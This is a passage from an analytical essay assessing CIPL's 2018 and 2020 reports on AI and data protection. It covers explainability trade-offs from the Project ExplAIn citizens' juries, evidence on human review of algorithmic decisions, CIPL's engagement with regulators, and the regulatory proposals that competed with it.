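CIPL argues that people want different amounts of transparency in different settings, citing Project ExplAIn, a joint project of the UK's ICO and the Alan Turing Institute. According to CIPL, the project "empirically demonstrated" that people cared more about accuracy than transparency in health care, and expected more transparency in recruitment and criminal justice.

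The ICO's interim report, *Project explAIn* (2019), describes two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. They spent five days hearing experts and discussing four imaginary cases. In each case they chose between three systems: A was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, B was 85% accurate and gave a partial one, and C was 95% accurate and gave none. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues published the votes in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021).

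| Case | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The votes support CIPL's broad point. Jurors thought a stroke patient needed the right diagnosis quickly, while a rejected job applicant could learn from an explanation or use it to challenge the decision. They also tended to expect explanations from AI in cases where they would expect them from a human, which fits CIPL's advice to take human decisions as the starting point.

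"Empirically demonstrated" is too strong, however. Only 36 jurors took part, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. The Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose B. Even in the kidney case, 13 of the 36 said an explanation was very or fairly important. The organisers also made jurors choose between accuracy and explanation, a choice that many real systems do not require. Van der Veer and colleagues note that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones.

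The ICO adds that the questions may have led jurors to think of the majority who receive a correct decision rather than the few who receive a wrong one. The people most likely to want an explanation are in that minority. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) reanalysed the findings and argued that they could be interpreted differently, especially if one considers other forms of explanation.

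None of the four cases involved a loan. A loan decision resembles the recruitment case more than the medical ones, because the applicant can correct her data or change her behaviour and apply again. If the juries are any guide, she should get at least a partial explanation.

CIPL leaves out a finding from the same project that weakens its "black box" argument. The ICO and the Turing Institute also held three discussions with people who develop, buy or oversee AI systems, most of them from private companies. Some of the executives said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, and that cost was more likely to be the real obstacle. The ICO concluded that participants generally did not see technical feasibility as a problem. Their view is relevant because they would have had to provide the explanations, though they may have been too optimistic about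 the most complex models.

### Is human review counterproductive?

In the 2018 report, CIPL says that human intervention in fast and autonomous AI may be "not only unnecessary but counterproductive", but that humans remain essential for evaluating results and correcting unfair decisions. By 2020, CIPL was recommending human involvement in design, testing and redress, while still warning that using people to restrain automation could limit AI to the level of human judgement.

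Later research supports the observation for some routine decisions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a similar problem outside the laboratory, among American judges who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better.

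Another reason for human review, besides average accuracy, is that a person may notice when a system has broken down. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the families and enough freedom to use it.

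Whether human review reduces errors also depends on which cases people review. Suppose a bank's program refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong refusals but also, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. If she reviews every case, she corrects 60 errors and makes 90 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 130. Now suppose she reviews only contested cases, and that half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal but only a tenth of the others do. She corrects 30 errors and makes 9, so the total falls to 79, because applicants who appeal are more likely to have been wrongly refused.

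Under Article 22, a company that relies on a contract or consent must offer human review to those who ask for it, but need not check every decision. CIPL's observation is therefore a good argument against having a person check every decision, but a weak one against the right to human review.

The law gives companies a reason to choose the worse arrangement, because a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22. In 2017 CIPL wanted to make this easier and suggested that a review of how the algorithm works could count as human intervention, although it also said that intervention must relate to a specific decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them, and that their presence can make a faulty system look safe. Green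 would require agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. A bank could test its own oversight by giving reviewers a sample of past refusals that it knows were wrong and counting how many they reverse.

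## How the report was used and received

CIPL meant the first report to open a discussion with regulators, and that discussion continued for the next sixteen months. CIPL posted the report on Futurium, a European Commission website for public discussion of policy. It also wrote the introduction there, so the copy is not a Commission document, although its web address makes it easy to mistake for one.

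The main meetings appear in CIPL's project timeline and in a note to the second report.

| Date | Place | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2018 | Brussels | Companies only, on AI and data protection |
| 13 November 2018 | Washington | Hearing of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| 16 November 2018 | Singapore | Working session with Singapore's data protection regulator |
| 12 March 2019 | London | European regulators and companies |
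| 27 June 2019 | Brussels | European Commission, on its expert group's ethics guidelines |
| 18 July 2019 | Singapore | Asian regulators and companies |
| September 2019 | London | The UK's ICO, on auditing AI |
| 14 January 2020 | Brussels | Companies, on how Europe should regulate AI |

CIPL's timeline describes the FTC hearing as a discussion of the report at which Fred Cate spoke "on behalf of CIPL". Outsiders may not have seen it that way, since Armstrong and Kim (2018), in *Summary of FTC Hearing #7*, identify Cate only as a law professor and do not mention the report. By their account, Cate said that Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, is broad enough to cover almost any consumer protection problem. Since many consumers ignore privacy notices, Cate suggested that it may sometimes be better to require companies to keep records and produce them if consumers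 suffer harm.

Other speakers also thought few new laws were needed, but some were more critical of companies. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wanted the FTC to ask companies hard questions. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that companies keep their algorithms opaque more because they fear exposing trade secrets than because of "black box" complexity. Executives in the ICO's discussions made a similar point about cost a few months later.

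CIPL writes in the second report that six messages emerged from its meetings "with remarkable consistency". One is that existing law can provide much of the protection people need, and another is that people should not demand more of AI at the start than humans can manage. But CIPL organised most of these meetings, and because it usually attributes views to "participants", a reader usually can't tell whether a regulator or a company held them.

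CIPL cites Singapore's model framework for AI in support of a risk-based approach, and the ICO for the idea that an impact assessment should be a "living document". CIPL's own influence on regulators is harder to establish. Singapore's regulator proposed its framework in January 2019, two months after the session with CIPL, but it had already called for "light-touch" governance in June 2018, before the first report came out.

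### The programme of the second report

The second report is more optimistic about the law than the first. In 2018 CIPL found AI in tension with most data protection principles, but by 2020 it saw "sufficient flexibility in most data protection laws" for companies to comply. Both claims can be true only if regulators accept the kind of flexible readings CIPL proposes.

CIPL's first general recommendation is that rules be technology-neutral. It argues that people are uneasy when a machine makes an important decision about them, whatever software it runs, so the law should address the decision. If lawmakers do regulate AI, CIPL wants them to build on existing laws, set outcomes instead of detailed procedures, and let companies experiment under a regulator's supervision.

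The argument works well for the refused loan, since a simple points table can reject an applicant as unfairly as a neural network can. It works less well for problems that come from machine learning itself, such as a language model reproducing someone's contact details from its training data.

The next element is risk assessment. CIPL wants companies to consider how sensitive the data are and how much their use affects people, and to add controls as either increases. It also wants companies to consider "reticence risks", the harm to individuals and society from not going ahead with a project.

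Suppose the hospital with the old chest scans expects its tumour detector to catch 40 cancers a year earlier than doctors would. It also estimates a 1% chance each year of a leak that would expose 10,000 patients, an average of 100 a year. An assessment of privacy risk alone would focus on the leak. CIPL would also count the 40 later diagnoses as a harm of abandoning the project.

Weighing the benefits of using data against the risks is reasonable, because refusing to use data can hurt people too. But the calculation doesn't show how many exposed patient records would outweigh one late diagnosis, and the patients who bear the risk are mostly not the ones who benefit. CIPL accepts that assessing risk does not reduce the duty to comply with the law, yet it also writes that compelling benefits may override high risks. Because the organisation that wants to use the data estimates both, an outside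 check would be important.

CIPL proposes a data review board, a committee that examines new uses of data before a company adopts them. Ideally, its members would come from outside the company, and it would have a fixed role in the company's decisions. CIPL cites Axon, the largest US maker of police body cameras, which followed its ethics board's advice in 2019 and kept facial recognition out of its cameras.

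Events at Axon later also showed that such boards can raise useful objections but are a poor substitute for a regulator, because they can only advise. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for a Taser-armed drone against its board's advice, and nine members resigned. Axon then paused the project, so the board had some influence, but mainly through the publicity its members created by resigning.

The last two elements are redress and company accountability. CIPL organises accountability as a wheel with seven parts:

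- supervision by senior managers
- assessment of risks
- internal rules
- openness about the use of data
- staff training
- regular checks
- enforcement when something goes wrong

An appendix lists practices that companies reported under each heading, such as testing for bias before release and training data scientists to avoid it. CIPL presents them as a starting point, not as requirements. The "enforcement" part consists of useful steps that the company takes itself: handling complaints, correcting decisions, collecting feedback and supervising AI.

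### Cate and Dockery want a new law

Cate, an adviser to CIPL, reached a different conclusion from much the same material in an article with Dockery, published in a law journal of Seoul National University. They argue that AI and data protection law conflict so deeply that trying to reconcile them may weaken privacy or obstruct useful AI. CIPL's first report had attempted such a reconciliation by calling for "reasonable interpretation of existing laws by regulators".

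Their five reforms have close relatives in CIPL's second report, which came out later and cites the article.

| Cate and Dockery's reform | Closest idea in CIPL's second report |
|---|---|
| Rely less on consent and make companies liable for reasonably foreseeable harm | Companies should become better "data stewards" and take more responsibility |
| Turn risk management into a profession with shared standards | Companies should assess risks, benefits and reticence risks |
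| Judge data by their use and impact more than by how a company collected them | Training is usually compatible with the original purpose because it is low in risk |
| Agree on which harms count, with national regulators leading the work | Everyone needs a better understanding of harms |
| Guarantee transparency and redress, backed by effective enforcement | Match disclosure to the audience and offer quick redress |

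The biggest difference, in the first row, is liability. Cate and Dockery would free companies from many notices and consent forms but make them liable for harm they could have foreseen. CIPL keeps the idea of stewardship as good practice but does not propose that liability, so companies would gain the flexibility without the most costly obligation.

Cate and Dockery also provide one of the best objections to CIPL's proposal to treat training as compatible with almost any original purpose of data collection. They criticise legal systems for "interpreting 'not incompatible' so broadly as to undermine the principle" of purpose specification, and CIPL's proposal comes close to doing this. Cate and Dockery would also give the original purpose less weight, but by openly changing the law, so that legislators could debate the change and ask for something in return.

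Cate and Dockery's proposal to replace rules about collection with liability for harm would protect people only if they could find out what happened and prove it. The harm may be hard to prove if a model reveals a diagnosis years after training. Cate and Dockery concede that, even after almost fifty years of regulation, neither scholars nor lawmakers have a clear account of what counts as harm in data protection. Replacing the collection rules before they have one would be risky.

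### A trade notice and an editorial

Cate and Dockery's article shows that people close to CIPL used the report, but it is not an independent assessment. The notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is not one either. *CIPL publishes report on AI and data protection* is a one-paragraph summary based on a blog post by CIPL's law firm, and it gives no opinion of the report.

A 2018 editorial in the journal *International Data Privacy Law*, *Expanding the Artificial Intelligence-Data Protection Debate*, is less independent of the report than it first appears. In it, Cate, Kuner and colleagues argue that AI may require lawmakers to rethink basic data protection principles. They repeat word for word the first report's sentence about more data being better than less, and use several of the same quotations, including Paul Ohm's question about explaining the unexplainable. They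 cite neither CIPL nor its report, and identify Cate only as one of the journal's editors.

The shared wording suggests that the two texts are partly one source, with Cate as the obvious link, though a reader could easily take them for separate sources that agree. Still, five other editors signed the editorial, including Christopher Kuner, the editor-in-chief, so the argument had some support beyond Cate. The editors also gave it a different emphasis, writing that the old principles may need rethinking partly because those principles "do too little to protect privacy". They recommend developing risk management, accountability, data review boards and speedy redress, all of which CIPL included in its programme just over a year later.

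### What others proposed at the time

The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC) was meeting in Brussels on 23 October 2018, the day of CIPL's companies-only session. The conference adopted the *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The French and Italian data protection authorities wrote it with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Fourteen other authorities co-sponsored it, including the Norwegian and UK regulators, whom CIPL had quoted on AI's need for data.

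Like CIPL, the commissioners recognised AI's benefits, recommended impact assessments and independent ethics committees, and accepted that different audiences need different information. But under their first principle, on fairness, organisations should respect people's reasonable expectations and use data only in ways "not incompatible with the original purpose of their collection".

CIPL later put much more weight on harm. Its second report recommends judging fairness by the potential for harm to individuals "rather than the expectations of a hypothetical reasonable person". In the hospital's case, the commissioners would first ask what patients expected when doctors scanned their chests, while CIPL would first ask whether training could hurt them. The UK regulator had used the expectations test against the Royal Free in 2017. The commissioners also wanted organisations to consider effects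 on groups and society, and saw a need for "boundaries on certain uses". Under CIPL's assessments, companies would set most such limits themselves.

The commissioners opened their declaration to public consultation. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL submits comments to ICDPPC Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection* (2019), CIPL replied on 25 January 2019 that it shared many of their views, but recommended changes or clarifications to all six of the declaration's principles. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the declaration on the same day in its *Response to ICDPPC public consultation on Ethics and Data Protection* (2019).

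The commissioners also set up a permanent working group on AI. By the time of the ICDPPC's *WG on Ethics and Data protection in AI Activity report* (2019), 19 delegations and observers had joined or expressed interest. The International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications, a separate group of regulators and experts, met in New Zealand in November 2018. In its *Working Paper on Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the group predicted mass adoption of AI within five years and urged careful attention to individual rights to temper the enthusiasm.

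The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was working on the same problem. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote *Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) for the committee that oversees the Council's data protection treaty. The revised version is dated 15 October, five days after CIPL's report. Mantelero covered both "challenges and possible remedies", while CIPL left its remedies for later.

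The committee issued guidelines in January 2019, which the Council of Europe reprinted with Mantelero's report in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019). Under the guidelines, developers should take a precautionary approach and cut unnecessary, redundant or marginal personal data during development and training. A year later, CIPL gave nearly the opposite advice, that regulators should apply data minimisation less strictly to training than to deployment. The guidelines also protect human decision-makers' freedom not to follow an AI system's recommendation, while CIPL had warned that human intervention could be counterproductive.

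These texts show that CIPL's description of the problem was fairly ordinary for 2018. Regulators also knew that AI needs large amounts of data and can be hard to explain. The main difference was that regulators wanted to apply the existing principles carefully in response, while CIPL wanted to read them more flexibly.

### CIPL's later work

CIPL built on the two reports, which its website calls "flagship reports on AI". It responded to the EU's draft AI Act in 2021 and to the UK's plans for regulating AI in 2022, and published ten recommendations for global AI regulation in 2023. A third report followed in February 2024. For this work CIPL collected examples of accountability from its member companies, partly to "showcase the measures organizations have taken". The examples may help other companies, but a collection made for this purpose is unlikely to cover failures in much detail.

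On its project page, which has a 2025 copyright notice, CIPL still describes the central problem much as it did in the first report. It asks how companies can comply with the law when they use data for "unforeseen, unpredictable purposes" and their own programmers do not always understand the machines. That description fits today's general-purpose language models better than it fits most of the systems CIPL surveyed in 2018.
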